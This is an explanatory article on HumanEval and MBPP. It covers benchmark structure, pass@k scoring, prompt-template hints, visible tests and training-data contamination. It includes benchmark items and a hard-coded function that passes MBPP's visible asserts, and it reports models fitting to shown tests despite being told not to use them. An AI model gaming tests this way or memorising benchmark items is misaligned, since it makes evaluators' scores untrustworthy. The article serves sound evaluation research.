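# Data leakage and prompt-format confounds in the HumanEval and MBPP code benchmarks

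## What HumanEval and MBPP show a model and how they score it

HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) are two collections of short Python exercises that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes code. Each exercise pairs a request for one function with automatic tests. A researcher sends the request to the model, runs the code it returns, and counts the exercise as solved only if the code passes every test. Both collections appeared in the summer of 2021 and quickly became two of the most common benchmarks for code-writing models.

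A prompt, the text a model receives, usually contains more than the *task description*, the plain-language statement of what the code must do. It may also include import lines, the first line of the function, worked examples, or the tests themselves. These additions are the *template*. The template can give clues about the answer, lead a model to reproduce a solution from its training data, or specify a detail that an evaluator wants the model to choose. Without the template, however, a correct program may fail the tests.

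### Two problems, part by part

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, together with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub. They wrote all 164 problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many existing exercises. For example, more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces.

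A HumanEval prompt consists of any necessary imports, a function signature and a docstring. The signature is the function's name, its parameters and, where given, their types and the return type. The docstring is the explanatory text directly under the signature.

Google introduced MBPP a month later. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge to write a short problem statement, a working solution and three tests for each problem. The solution that comes with a problem is its *reference solution*. The table shows the first HumanEval problem, as OpenAI publishes it, beside an MBPP problem from Google Research's *Dataset Card for Mostly Basic Python Problems (mbpp)*.

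| Part | HumanEval/0 | MBPP task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | `from typing import List` | none |
| Function name | `has_close_elements` | `similar_elements`, visible only inside the tests |
| Parameters | `numbers` and `threshold` | two, without names |
| Types | a list of decimal numbers and one decimal number; returns true or false | none; the tests pass tuples |
| Task description | in the docstring: check whether any two numbers in the list lie closer together than the threshold | one sentence: find the elements that two lists share |
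| Examples | two, such as `has_close_elements([1.0, 2.0, 3.0], 0.5)` giving `False` | none besides the tests |
| Tests | seven, absent from the prompt | three, printed in the prompt |

The seven hidden tests for HumanEval/0 differ from the two examples in its prompt. The first two tests use the same list, which contains 3.9 and 4.0. The correct answer is true at a threshold of 0.3 and false at 0.05, so a function that ignores the threshold fails. Some prompts contain more than HumanEval/0's. The prompt for HumanEval/10, on building palindromes, starts with a finished helper function and then outlines the algorithm in the docstring.

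For MBPP, Austin and colleagues gave the model a one-sentence description of the task, a line stating that the code should satisfy certain tests, and the three tests that would later grade the program. Each test is an `assert`, a Python statement that stops the program with an error if its condition is false. One test for task 2 checks that `set(similar_elements((3, 4, 5, 6), (5, 7, 4, 10))) == set((4, 5))`. The prompt has no function signature or docstring, but a reader can work out the function's name, the number of arguments and one correct answer from that test.

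The usual MBPP prompt also opened with solved problems. According to the project's instructions, which are mirrored on GitVerse, these were tasks 2, 3 and 4, so the original set-up used `similar_elements` as a demonstration, not a test question.

### The tests call the function by name

HumanEval and MBPP both require the submitted function to have a particular name. In MBPP, the name appears in every assert. In HumanEval, the tests call a placeholder, `candidate`, which the grading program replaces with the function named in the dataset's `entry_point` field. If the submitted code defines no function with the required name, the problem counts as failed, even if the code is otherwise correct.

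This hardly mattered on HumanEval for the models of 2021. Those were *base models*, which only continue text, and a base model continues a HumanEval prompt by writing the indented body under the existing signature. Chen and colleagues cut the output off as soon as the model began a new function, class or top-level statement, so they graded only the function they wanted.

A chat model tends to rewrite the whole function and may rename it. EvalPlus, a widely used grading package, now accepts either a function body or a complete program. Researchers also use the prompt to discourage renaming. For example, the prompt that *ACES* (a 2026 paper on machine-written tests) reuses for HumanEval and MBPP includes an instruction not to modify any of the code provided.

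### Versions and sizes

Chen and colleagues count 7.7 tests per HumanEval problem on average. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, count 9.6, because four problems check the answer against more than 100 random inputs. Both averages are small, and wrong programs can pass the tests. For HumanEval/58, which asks for the sorted common elements of two lists, ChatGPT wrote code that passed all the original tests even though it sorted the elements and then turned them back into an unordered set.

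Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+ to catch such programs. They had ChatGPT read each reference solution and propose about 30 test inputs, and a mutation program altered those inputs to generate up to 1,000 more. A submitted program passes if its outputs match those of the reference solution. This method needs correct reference solutions, but 18 of the 164 originals were faulty. The one for checking dates, for example, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. Liu and colleagues rewrote them all. GPT-4 solved 125 problems on the larger test suite, compared with 145 on the original.

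Austin and colleagues noticed that some MBPP descriptions were ambiguous, that some functions took odd arguments (a list and, separately, its length), and that some tests expected behaviour the description didn't mention. They edited and checked a subset by hand. Their largest model solved 63% of 100 problems before editing and 79% of the same problems afterwards, so flawed questions caused a good part of its failures. The EvalPlus team later built MBPP+ from the edited subset.

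| Version | Problems | Average tests per problem |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 7.7 (9.6 by Liu and colleagues' count) |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 764 |
| MBPP, full | 974, of which 500 form the test split | 3 |
| MBPP, cleaned | 427 (426 in the original paper), of which 257 form the test split | about 3 |
| MBPP+ | 378 (399 before April 2024) | 108.5 at release |

The remaining 474 problems of the full MBPP are split into 374 for further training, 90 for validation and 10 for prompt examples. "MBPP" in a results table can therefore mean 500, 427, 378 or some other number of problems, and the choice affects the score. When the EvalPlus maintainers removed 21 broken tasks from MBPP+ in April 2024, they told users to expect the same models to score about 4 percentage points higher.

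### From tests to a score

The standard score is *pass@k*, the estimated probability that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes all the tests. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a correct program once and a wrong one the next time. Chen and colleagues draw *n* programs for each problem, count the *c* that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

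The fraction is the chance that *k* programs, drawn from the *n* without replacement, are all wrong. Subtracting it from one gives the chance that at least one is right, and the symbol in front averages this over the problems.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for one problem and 3 pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3, the share of correct programs. For *k* = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five of the ten programs, and 21 of them include only wrong programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

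Chen and colleagues show that the pass@k estimate $1-(1-\hat{p})^k$, where $\hat{p}$ is the pass@1 estimate, is biased downward. Here it gives $1 - 0.7^5$, about 0.83.

Scores depend heavily on *k*. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The first MBPP results also used many samples per problem. Austin and colleagues drew 80 programs for each and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed, which gave their largest model 59.6%. Most later papers report pass@1, often with greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most probable next token and produces a single answer per problem. Each HumanEval problem is then worth 0.6 percentage points.

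### Who still uses them

GPT-4 had already solved 88% of HumanEval by 2023, which leaves little room to tell the strongest models of 2026 apart. Researchers now use HumanEval and MBPP mainly in work on base models and small models, for which the problems are still hard enough and the continue-this-function format is convenient, and in papers that propose or test a method. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) ran five OpenAI models on HumanEval+ under 27 prompt variations. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) starts multi-turn conversations about code from problems in both collections, and *CHORD* (2026) uses MBPP to test a detector of false model output. Studies like these use the benchmarks to compare conditions, so a flaw in the prompt can directly affect the conclusion.

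### Four problems that share one name

Papers often put several different faults under the word "leakage". They have different causes, and a remedy for one does nothing for another.

*Contamination* is the presence of benchmark problems or solutions, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. For example, a model is contaminated if its training text included the public MBPP file, which contains the reference solution to `similar_elements`. *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, by Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, lists the presence of MBPP's exact phrasing in training datasets among the benchmark's main defects.

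*In-prompt leakage* is information in the prompt about the answer or the grading tests. MBPP's three visible asserts are the clearest case, but HumanEval has it too. The docstring of HumanEval/31, a problem on prime numbers, contains seven examples, all of which are among the problem's thirteen tests.

A *format conflict* occurs when an evaluator's instructions contradict something the template fixes. For example, an evaluator might ask for function names in camelCase, such as `hasCloseElements`, when the signature in the prompt uses `has_close_elements`. A model that follows the instruction fails the tests because they call the original name.

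*Interface mismatch* occurs when a function does the task but fails the tests because its name, arguments or return type differ from what the tests expect. A correct function named `common_items` fails all three asserts for MBPP task 2.

Contamination comes from the model's training, so rewriting the prompt does not undo it. The other three arise from the prompt and the tests, and would affect even a newly written problem. Contamination and in-prompt leakage tend to raise a score above what the model would get on an unfamiliar task with a bare description, while interface mismatch lowers it. In a format conflict, a model that meets the added requirement can fail the tests, and vice versa.

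Fixing one of these faults can also create another. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) translated both benchmarks into 18 other programming languages in *MultiPL-E*. They objected to grading MBPP answers with tests the model had already seen, so they removed the asserts from the prompt. The model could then invent the function's name or write no function at all. To prevent this, they added a signature to every prompt, taking the name and number of arguments from the hidden asserts.

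## What each part of the prompt template tells the model

The signature that Cassano and colleagues put in place of MBPP's asserts is a hint, but it is also a necessary part of the request, because any programmer needs to know a function's name and inputs. Programmers don't normally see the final tests in advance. Most parts of the template fall, to varying degrees, between necessary information like the signature and an advance look at the tests.

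### How the parts narrow down one problem

Cassano and colleagues reproduce an MBPP problem whose entire description is a request for a function that finds the smallest missing element in a sorted array. The table below adds the parts of a template to that description one at a time. MBPP supplies no types, so the row for types shows what a fully typed signature would add.

| Added to the prompt | Programs it rules out |
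|---|---|
| The name `smallest_missing` | correct programs that the tests cannot find |
| Three parameters | functions that take only the list |
| Types: a list of integers and two integers in, one integer out | functions that print the answer, or return `None` when no number is missing |
| `smallest_missing([0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6], 0, 6) == 7` | functions that return −1 when no number is missing |
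| `smallest_missing([0, 1, 2, 6, 9, 11, 15], 0, 6) == 3` | functions that always return the last number plus one |
| `smallest_missing([1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 11, 15], 0, 7) == 0` | functions that start counting at 1, or at the first number in the list (both return 5) |

A programmer who read only the description would most likely write a function with one argument, and every test would crash. Even with the name and the number of arguments, the programmer would have to guess where the count starts. Only the test that expects 0 shows this, because counting from 0, from 1 or from the first number in the list gives the same results on the tests that expect 7 and 3.

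The full MBPP prompt still doesn't specify what the last two arguments mean. They could be the positions of the first and last numbers to search, or the lowest and highest values to look for. A function written for either reading passes all three tests, and so does one that ignores both arguments.

Researchers now create gaps like this on purpose. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) uses a variant of MBPP+ in which each description omits one or more requirements, so that several programs are valid. The ordinary description of `smallest_missing` is already almost this underspecified.

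### The signature

On paper, a function's name adds very little. `smallest_missing` only repeats words from the description. Hiding the name lowers scores all the same.

Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2023), in *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation*, tested this by removing hints from both benchmarks. They divided each prompt into a name, a description and a set of examples, which they call "blocks of influence", and altered one or two of these at a time. To hide the name, they replaced it with `func` everywhere, including in the examples. Other substitutes, such as `XYZ`, gave the same results. They also deleted keywords from the descriptions, but only where an automatic check found a closely related word elsewhere in the prompt. For MBPP, they generated three input-output pairs per problem from the reference solutions instead of using the three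 asserts as examples.

Averaged over the models and both benchmarks, hiding the name cut scores by a relative 19%, removing the examples by 15%, and doing both by 25%. The table gives pass@1, in percent, for three of the models.

| Model | Benchmark | Full prompt | Name hidden | Examples removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | HumanEval | 49.4 | 44.5 | 41.4 | 34.1 |
| Codex | MBPP | 60.1 | 57.9 | 48.8 | 42.6 |
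| CodeGen-Mono 6B | HumanEval | 26.1 | 18.2 | 20.4 | 16.0 |
| CodeGen-Mono 6B | MBPP | 42.3 | 24.0 | 27.2 | 18.2 |
| InCoder 6B | HumanEval | 15.2 | 11.6 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| InCoder 6B | MBPP | 19.4 | 14.8 | 17.4 | 14.5 |

Mouselinos and colleagues attribute the loss from a hidden name to memorisation, arguing that the model has seen functions with similar names in training and copies pieces of them. That is plausible, but the scores alone can't establish it. Detailed documentation probably seldom follows a name like `func`, so the change might also lower the scores of a base model that had memorised nothing. To check how odd their altered prompts looked, the researchers had Codex estimate the probability of the text before and after. The estimates differed by less than 2% when only the name changed. This makes oddness a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that a descriptive name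 simply helps.

The loss also depends on the model. Codex, the strongest of the three, lost 2 to 5 percentage points without a meaningful name, while CodeGen lost 8 on HumanEval and 18 on MBPP.

One problem asks whether two distinct numbers in a list add up to zero, and both versions of the prompt included a description with everything the model needed. With the original name, `pairs_sum_to_zero`, and three examples, InCoder wrote a correct double loop over pairs. With the name `func` and no examples, it wrote `any(sum(x) == 0 for x in l)`, which crashes because it tries to add up each single number as if it were a list.

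A familiar prompt can also make a model recall memorized problems. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a model answered HumanEval/66 and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order.

Parameter names seem to help, at least in one language, and Python type annotations hardly matter. Cassano and colleagues deleted all type annotations from the Python prompts and found no significant change in Codex's HumanEval score. In TypeScript, where annotations are the norm, replacing the precise types with a catch-all type lowered the score by 2.5%. Perl functions have no named parameters, so the team's Perl prompts began by unpacking the arguments into named variables. Removing those lines lowered Codex's pass@1 by 8%. *PANGU-CODER* (Christopoulou, Lampouras and colleagues, 2022) also tested HumanEval prompts without types, on a small Huawei model, and found no consistent effect.

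All of these results date from 2022 and 2023, and the models involved solved less than half of HumanEval at the first attempt. Newer evidence on signatures comes from CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from 43 real Python projects. In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2025) took 221 CoderEval tasks and cut each prompt by hand to its statement of purpose. They then added five elements in every combination: the signature, two input-output examples, a list of packages, an instruction to think step by step, and a persona (a developer who follows best practice). This produced 32 versions of each task, or 7,072 prompts. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral Small each answered every prompt three times.

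The signature mattered most. GPT-4o solved 57.5% of the tasks with its best combination, the signature plus examples, and 47.1% with its worst, the step-by-step instruction alone. The packages, the persona and the step-by-step instruction had no significant effect on any of the three models.

Khojah and colleagues renamed every generated function before testing it, so a wrong name could not cause a failure, but including the signature in the prompt still helped. Without it, GPT-4o and Llama 3 often got the number or order of arguments wrong, which crashed the code. With it, failing code more often ran and returned a wrong answer. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from getting the interface right. The signature may also give some clue about the algorithm, since it made the models' code more similar to the human solution even though the comparison excluded the signatures.

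The effect is probably smaller on HumanEval. In this dataset, 144 of the 221 functions depend on other code in their class, file or project, which makes their arguments harder to guess from a description.

### Worked examples

An example can clarify a detail that the description leaves vague. In HumanEval/136, the function must return the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list as a pair, with `None` where there is no such number. The first example gives `(None, 1)` for the list `[2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]`, which shows that one value can be `None` while the other is an integer.

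Cassano and colleagues reproduce a Codex program that fails on this input. The program replaces the empty list of negative numbers with `None` and then takes the maximum of `None`, which raises an error. Codex had the example in its prompt and still wrote code that contradicts it. The same input is also one of the problem's twelve tests. Christopoulou and colleagues describe the examples in HumanEval's prompts as distinct from the grading tests, but that isn't true of HumanEval/136 or of HumanEval/31, the prime-number problem.

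Codex could not run its code, so an example could only influence what it wrote. Christopoulou and colleagues also used the examples as tests. They generated 200 programs per problem, discarded those that failed the examples, and graded the rest. They could do this for the 136 of 164 problems that had usable examples. Where an example is also a grading test, as in HumanEval/136, this filter applies part of the grading in advance.

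Without such a filter, the benefit of examples varies a lot between models:

- PanGu-Coder, the Huawei model, has 317 million parameters and scored 17.1% on HumanEval with examples and 17.1% without them.
- In the experiments of Mouselinos and colleagues, a 1.6-billion-parameter InCoder scored 11.3% either way, while Codex dropped from 49.4% to 41.4%.
- In the CoderEval experiments, examples significantly helped GPT-4o and Llama 3 but not Mistral.

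Models that code better also seem to benefit more from examples, which would mean that this part of the template reveals more as models improve. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a handful of models, and the recent ones were tested on a different benchmark.

Cassano and colleagues found that Codex scored significantly lower on their translated HumanEval when they removed the examples from the prompts, with a noticeable loss in about half a dozen languages. MBPP was easier than HumanEval for nearly every pairing of model and language they tested, but Codex did not do substantially better on MBPP in the languages where removing the examples had noticeably lowered its score. They suspect this is because their version of MBPP has no examples in its prompts.

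### Tests that also grade the answer

Because MBPP's three visible asserts also grade the answer, a program can be wrong in general and still get full marks. This one passes all three tests for `smallest_missing`:

```python
def smallest_missing(numbers, a, b):
    if numbers[0] == 1:
        return 0
    return 7 if numbers[-1] == 6 else 3
```

A capable model would rarely write anything this crude. A milder kind of fitting is more likely and harder to object to. A model that is unsure whether to count from 0 or from 1 can look at the tests and pick whichever option passes. It then gets credit for knowing a rule that it took from the same tests used to score it.

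Researchers still differ over whether to put MBPP's tests in the prompt. *LightMTP* (2026) keeps the original format, with the three asserts in the prompt, and grades on the same three. *PaT* (Yoon, Lee et al., 2026) treats MBPP as having no public tests and has the model write its own.

The argument for showing the tests is that the descriptions are incomplete without them. Nobody could know from the description that `smallest_missing` takes three arguments or that the count starts at 0, and a wrong guess doesn't show that a model codes badly. But a test is much less useful as a check once the model has seen it, which is why Cassano and colleagues hid the asserts.

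The objection seems to be more to using the same tests in the prompt and for grading than to showing them to the model. An evaluator could show the three asserts and then grade on the much larger MBPP+ suite. The model would still get the specification, but a program fitted only to those three inputs would very likely fail.

The double use is most serious for systems that can run code. *PaT* generates a program, runs it on tests, and calls a more compute-intensive planning step only if the program fails. If it ran the grading asserts, the results would reveal the program's grade before submission. The tests it writes itself, 6.7 per problem on average, are much less reliable. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HumanEval, only 63.4% of the problems had entirely correct generated tests.

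Other papers use different formats. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes MBPP's tests as hidden, and its grading code adds the correct signature if the model leaves it out. *Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of code attribution, tells the model to follow "the given signature", but its prompt has slots only for the description and the function's name. For `smallest_missing`, a model would have to guess that the function takes three arguments. Scores from these different setups are not comparable, even on the same problems.

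#### How much the visible tests are worth

Christopoulou and colleagues measured this on MBPP in 2022. They ran PanGu-Coder with and without the tests in the prompt. Then they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the 474 problems outside MBPP's test split, again with and without tests, and repeated the comparison. For HumanEval, "tests" means the examples in the docstring. The scores are pass@1, in percent.

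| Fine-tuning on MBPP | Tests in the prompt | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 17.4 | 16.5 |
| none | yes | 16.2 | 17.1 |
| without tests | no | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| without tests | yes | 23.6 | 13.4 |
| with tests | no | 21.0 | 16.5 |
| with tests | yes | 25.4 | 15.2 |

Before fine-tuning, the tests did not improve pass@1 on MBPP. After fine-tuning, they added about 4 points, and the gap between no tests and tests in both places was 5.4 points, or 27 of the 500 problems. HumanEval showed no such gain. Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that examples add less there because HumanEval's descriptions are longer and more detailed.

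The small model apparently had to learn to use asserts. Its original training data paired docstrings with code, so a list of asserts before a function would have been unfamiliar. These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, since newer models use visible tests without special training.

Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui showed this in *Artificial or Just Artful?* (December 2025), using 148 hard tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of more realistic programming problems with an average of 5.6 tests per task. They gave five models a short request with none, half or all of the tests. In two further versions, they added the instruction "You must NOT use them to write your code". In every condition, a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

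| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Phi-4 | OpenCoder 8B | Ministral 8B | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 24.3 | 23.6 | 17.6 | 15.5 | 24.4 |
| Half of the tests | 41.2 | 42.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 39.5 |
| Half, with the ban | 40.5 | 39.9 | 31.1 | 27.0 | 37.8 |
| All tests | 50.7 | 54.7 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| All, with the ban | 50.0 | 56.8 | 38.5 | 37.8 | 52.4 |

Showing the models all the tests roughly doubled their scores, but the results with half of the tests are better evidence of where the gain comes from. A program fitted only to the visible half would usually fail on the hidden half, so fitting of that kind can't explain most of Phi-4's rise from 23.6% to 42.6%. More likely, the tests supplied details missing from the short request, such as the exact form of the output. The further rise to 54.7% with all the tests could come from fitting or from more specification, and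 the experiment can't separate the two. Seeing all the tests also did some harm. The models newly passed between 213 and 230 of the 854 individual tests, but newly failed between 32 and 49.

The ban barely changed the scores. Ben Sghaier and colleagues take this as evidence that models override explicit prohibitions. They may be right, but it's unclear what obeying would look like, since a model that has read the expected output can hardly write as if it hadn't. The ban did change the code. With half of the tests visible, Phi-4's programs differed from its no-test versions by an average of 39 lines without the ban and 16 lines with it, for nearly the same score. For MBPP, then, telling a model to ignore the asserts is no substitute for leaving them out of the prompt.

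It is unclear how well these numbers apply to MBPP. The BigCodeBench tasks are much harder, and the researchers deliberately chose the version with short requests, which leaves more of the required behavior to be inferred from the tests. MBPP's one-sentence descriptions also lack detail, but its functions are far simpler.

### Prompts that mislead

The template can help the model, fairly or unfairly, but it sometimes contains mistakes. In *The Fault in our Stars*, Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024) examined 3,566 prompts from nine code benchmarks for faults. Two researchers judged each prompt independently and a third settled disagreements.

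In a sample of 132 HumanEval prompts, 9.1% (about twelve) had a function name that did not match what the function should do, and 1.5% (about two) had an example with a wrong result. Another 17.4% contained spelling or grammar errors. In a sample of 261 MBPP prompts, 3.1% had mismatched names.

A wrong example in the docstring can mislead the model. HumanEval/47 asks for the median of a list, and its docstring gives 15.0 as the median of `[-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20]`. The hidden test expects the true median, 8.0, so a program that reproduced the example would fail. Siddiq and colleagues print a more debatable case, `longest`, which returns the longest string in a list, or `None` if the list is empty. Its docstring has a blank line after the call with the empty list, where the researchers would write `None`. But an interactive Python session displays nothing when a function returns `None`, so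 the blank line follows the usual convention.

To see whether the faults matter, the team repaired HumanEval's prompts in Python and in a Java translation. They made one version that fixed each type of fault and another that fixed them all, then had five models write 20 programs for each prompt. The results showed no consistent trend. With all faults repaired, GPT-3.5's pass@1 rose from 24.9% to 27.5% on the Python problems but fell from 87.6% to 71.3% on the Java problems. CodeGen-2.5's fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the Python problems.

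There are several reasons not to read much into these numbers. Every model scored zero on the prompts with corrected names, including GPT-3.5, which had solved the same six Java problems 87.5% of the time under the old names. The most likely explanation is that the models used the new names while the tests still called the old ones. The result for correcting wrong examples comes from a single Java prompt. The Python scores are also suspiciously low for every model. GPT-3.5 scored below the 28.8% that Codex reached in 2021, despite solving nearly nine in ten of the Java versions, which suggests a problem in the Python grading. The audit gives a reasonable estimate of how often HumanEval's prompts contain mistakes, but how many points those mistakes take off a model's score is still unknown.

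## How benchmark problems enter training data and inflate scores

HumanEval and MBPP are small public files that people copy freely, so training data drawn from public code is likely to include some of their problems. The number is hard to measure and depends heavily on what counts as a copy.

### Copies on GitHub and elsewhere on the web

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand to avoid exercises already solved on GitHub, but the benchmark itself has since been copied there. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) reports that a GitHub search found every HumanEval prompt, with at least 43 hits for each and a median of 99. Many hits were exact duplicates, which suggests that people had copied the whole dataset into their own repositories. Developers download public repositories in bulk for training data, so they also collect these copies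 unless someone filters them out.

Most filters look for shared runs of words or matching hashes (short fingerprints of a text). Matton and colleagues point out that this works worse for code than for prose. Renaming a variable breaks the match without changing the program's behavior. Changing one word can also produce a different task, such as checking whether a string is a verb instead of a float.

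Benchmark problems also enter training data in other forms. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups, which keep a problem's structure but not its wording. It also lists deliberate inclusion by developers who want to raise their scores.

MBPP has an additional weakness, because some of its problems were online before the benchmark existed. Austin and colleagues let their crowdworkers consult the internet, and *MHPP* (Dai, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that many of the problems appear on tutorial sites such as GeeksforGeeks. A model can therefore train on an MBPP problem even if its training data doesn't include the benchmark.

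Dai's team, which was building a harder benchmark, flagged 65.4% of MBPP's test set as contaminated. They searched Bing for each problem's description and flagged the problem if a result scored above 0.7 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. A match shows that similar text is on the web, but not that any particular model trained on it. MBPP's descriptions are short, about 16 words on average, and many follow the same formula, so a page about a slightly different task could exceed the threshold.

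### Training sets written by other models

Developers also train models on exercises written by other models. They typically collect some coding tasks, ask a strong model for variations and solutions, sometimes run tests to discard wrong solutions, and train the new model on the rest. If a benchmark problem is among the starting tasks, its variations end up in the training data.

Matton and colleagues searched for leaked benchmark problems in evol-instruct, a widely used dataset of about 110,000 coding tasks. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the closest match to each HumanEval problem. One problem, `x_or_y`, returns one value if a number is prime and another if it isn't. Its closest match is a C++ version with a reworded description but the same function name and examples, in which `x_or_y(7, 34, 12)` returns 34 and `x_or_y(15,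 8, 5)` returns 5. The dataset also contains HumanEval's `make_a_pile` with one extra parameter.

Two people who independently wrote an exercise about prime numbers would hardly choose the same name and the same six numbers, so at least some of evol-instruct must come from HumanEval.

When Cohere researchers added evol-instruct to the fine-tuning data of the company's Command R Refresh model, the model's HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%. Its score did not change on LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), a set of 161 new problems that the researchers had commissioned.

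This fits with leakage, but Matton and colleagues also offer another explanation. The range of short, interview-style exercises is limited, and a large synthetic dataset may cover most of them without copying any benchmark. Training on it would make the model better at the kind of task HumanEval contains. LBPP's problems are also harder, so practice on easy exercises might not help with them even if nothing had leaked.

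### Usage logs and the choice of checkpoint

Companies that sell access to a model can also collect benchmark problems from their customers' requests. An outside researcher who tests the model on HumanEval sends the company every problem. If the company later samples real requests, has people write good answers to them, and trains on the result, its training data may include HumanEval problems with correct solutions. Matton and colleagues raise this as a possibility. They found that a commercial model could complete HumanEval prompts they had cut off partway, which suggests the model was trained on HumanEval but doesn't show how the problems got into its training data.

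Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may release the one with the best HumanEval score. This can inflate the score even though no benchmark problem enters the training data, so it is not contamination as defined here. Matton and colleagues compare it to p-hacking, where a scientist runs many analyses and reports the most favorable one.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each has an 80% chance of solving any given problem. On 164 problems, the standard deviation of the score is

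$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{164}} \approx 3.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

The best of ten independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen checkpoint would look nearly 5 points better than it is. Checkpoints of one model tend to pass and fail the same problems, so the actual inflation is probably smaller.

### Searching for the exact text

The simplest way to measure contamination is to search the training data for the benchmark's text. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) did this for *The Stack*, their 3.1-terabyte collection of openly licensed source code from GitHub. They had already trained several small models (350 million parameters each) when they discovered that the data contained benchmark problems. A word-for-word search of their Python files, including those without an open license, found 338 files with a HumanEval prompt and one with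 an MBPP prompt.

Kocetkov and colleagues removed the files containing benchmark problems from two versions of their training data and retrained the models. HumanEval pass@1 rose from 16.6% to 17.3% on one version and fell from 13.9% to 12.9% on the other, so the leak had no clear effect. They suspect that models this small memorize little and that the data contained too few copies of the problems to matter.

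Exact searches miss reworded problems. As an example of how little such searches can detect, Matton and colleagues cite one that found only 1.22% of HumanEval in OSCAR, a large collection of web text. Reworded problems can still raise scores a great deal. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), training on reworded HumanEval problems raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama from 32.9% to 67.7%.

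### Searching for similar programs

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for the reference solutions instead of the prompts. They slid a window the length of each solution through the training data, one character at a time, and scored each passage from 0 to 100 by how few single-character edits would turn it into the solution. For each problem, they rescored the 500 highest-scoring passages with Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student programs, which compares code structure and ignores names. They used the higher of the two scores and counted a problem as "seen" if its best score was 100.

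The text and structure scores detect different copies. One training file contained an MBPP solution with nearly every line commented out, and it scored 91 on text and 0 on structure. Another file contained a function that checks whether a graph is "simple", which did the same thing as MBPP's test for distinct numbers. That function scored 79 on text and 93 on structure.

Riddell and his coauthors applied the method to The Stack and to The Pile, an older mixed collection of text and code. They also measured how three models trained on these collections scored with and without the problems seen in training.

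| Model | Trained on | Benchmark | Problems seen | Score on all problems | Score without seen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | The Stack | HumanEval | 31 (18.9%) | 30.5% | 22.6% |
| CodeGen-NL 16B | The Pile | HumanEval | 20 (12.2%) | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Pythia 12B | The Pile | HumanEval | 20 (12.2%) | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | The Stack | MBPP | 104 (20.8%) | 41.6% | 33.8% |
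| CodeGen-NL 16B | The Pile | MBPP | 18 (3.6%) | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Pythia 12B | The Pile | MBPP | 18 (3.6%) | 17.8% | 17.0% |

The Stack had already been filtered for exact copies of both benchmarks, so these 31 and 104 solutions are what the filter missed. The MBPP figure is surprising because Kocetkov and colleagues had found only one file with an MBPP prompt. The likely reason is that code like MBPP's solutions is common on GitHub, while the crowdworkers' one-sentence descriptions are not.

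Riddell and colleagues present their figures as a minimum because they searched for only one correct solution per problem, although most problems have many, and covered only the GitHub part of The Pile and the Python part of The Stack. But the method also produces false matches. One MBPP problem asks for the number of positive values in a list, and Dolos gave a perfect score to a function that counts the values of zero or less. Very short solutions are also a problem. The reference solution for finding the closest number smaller than *n* is just `return (N - 1)`, which matched code in the training data at least ten times. StarCoderBase still got the problem wrong, presumably because nothing in the training data connected that line to the problem description.

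### How many points a seen solution adds

Dropping the seen problems lowers every score in the table, but that alone doesn't prove that the models were recalling answers. Programs that turn up often on GitHub may simply be the easy ones. The inflation of a score is

$$\text{inflation} = c \times (r - a)$$

where *c* is the share of problems seen, *r* is the model's success rate on them, and *a* is the rate it would have reached on those same problems without having seen them. The difficulty is that nobody can observe *a* directly.

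Of the 104 MBPP problems whose solutions were in The Stack, only two were also in The Pile, so almost none were in CodeGen-NL's training data. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of the whole test set, so these problems were probably harder than average. But StarCoderBase, which was trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of them and 33.8% of the rest.

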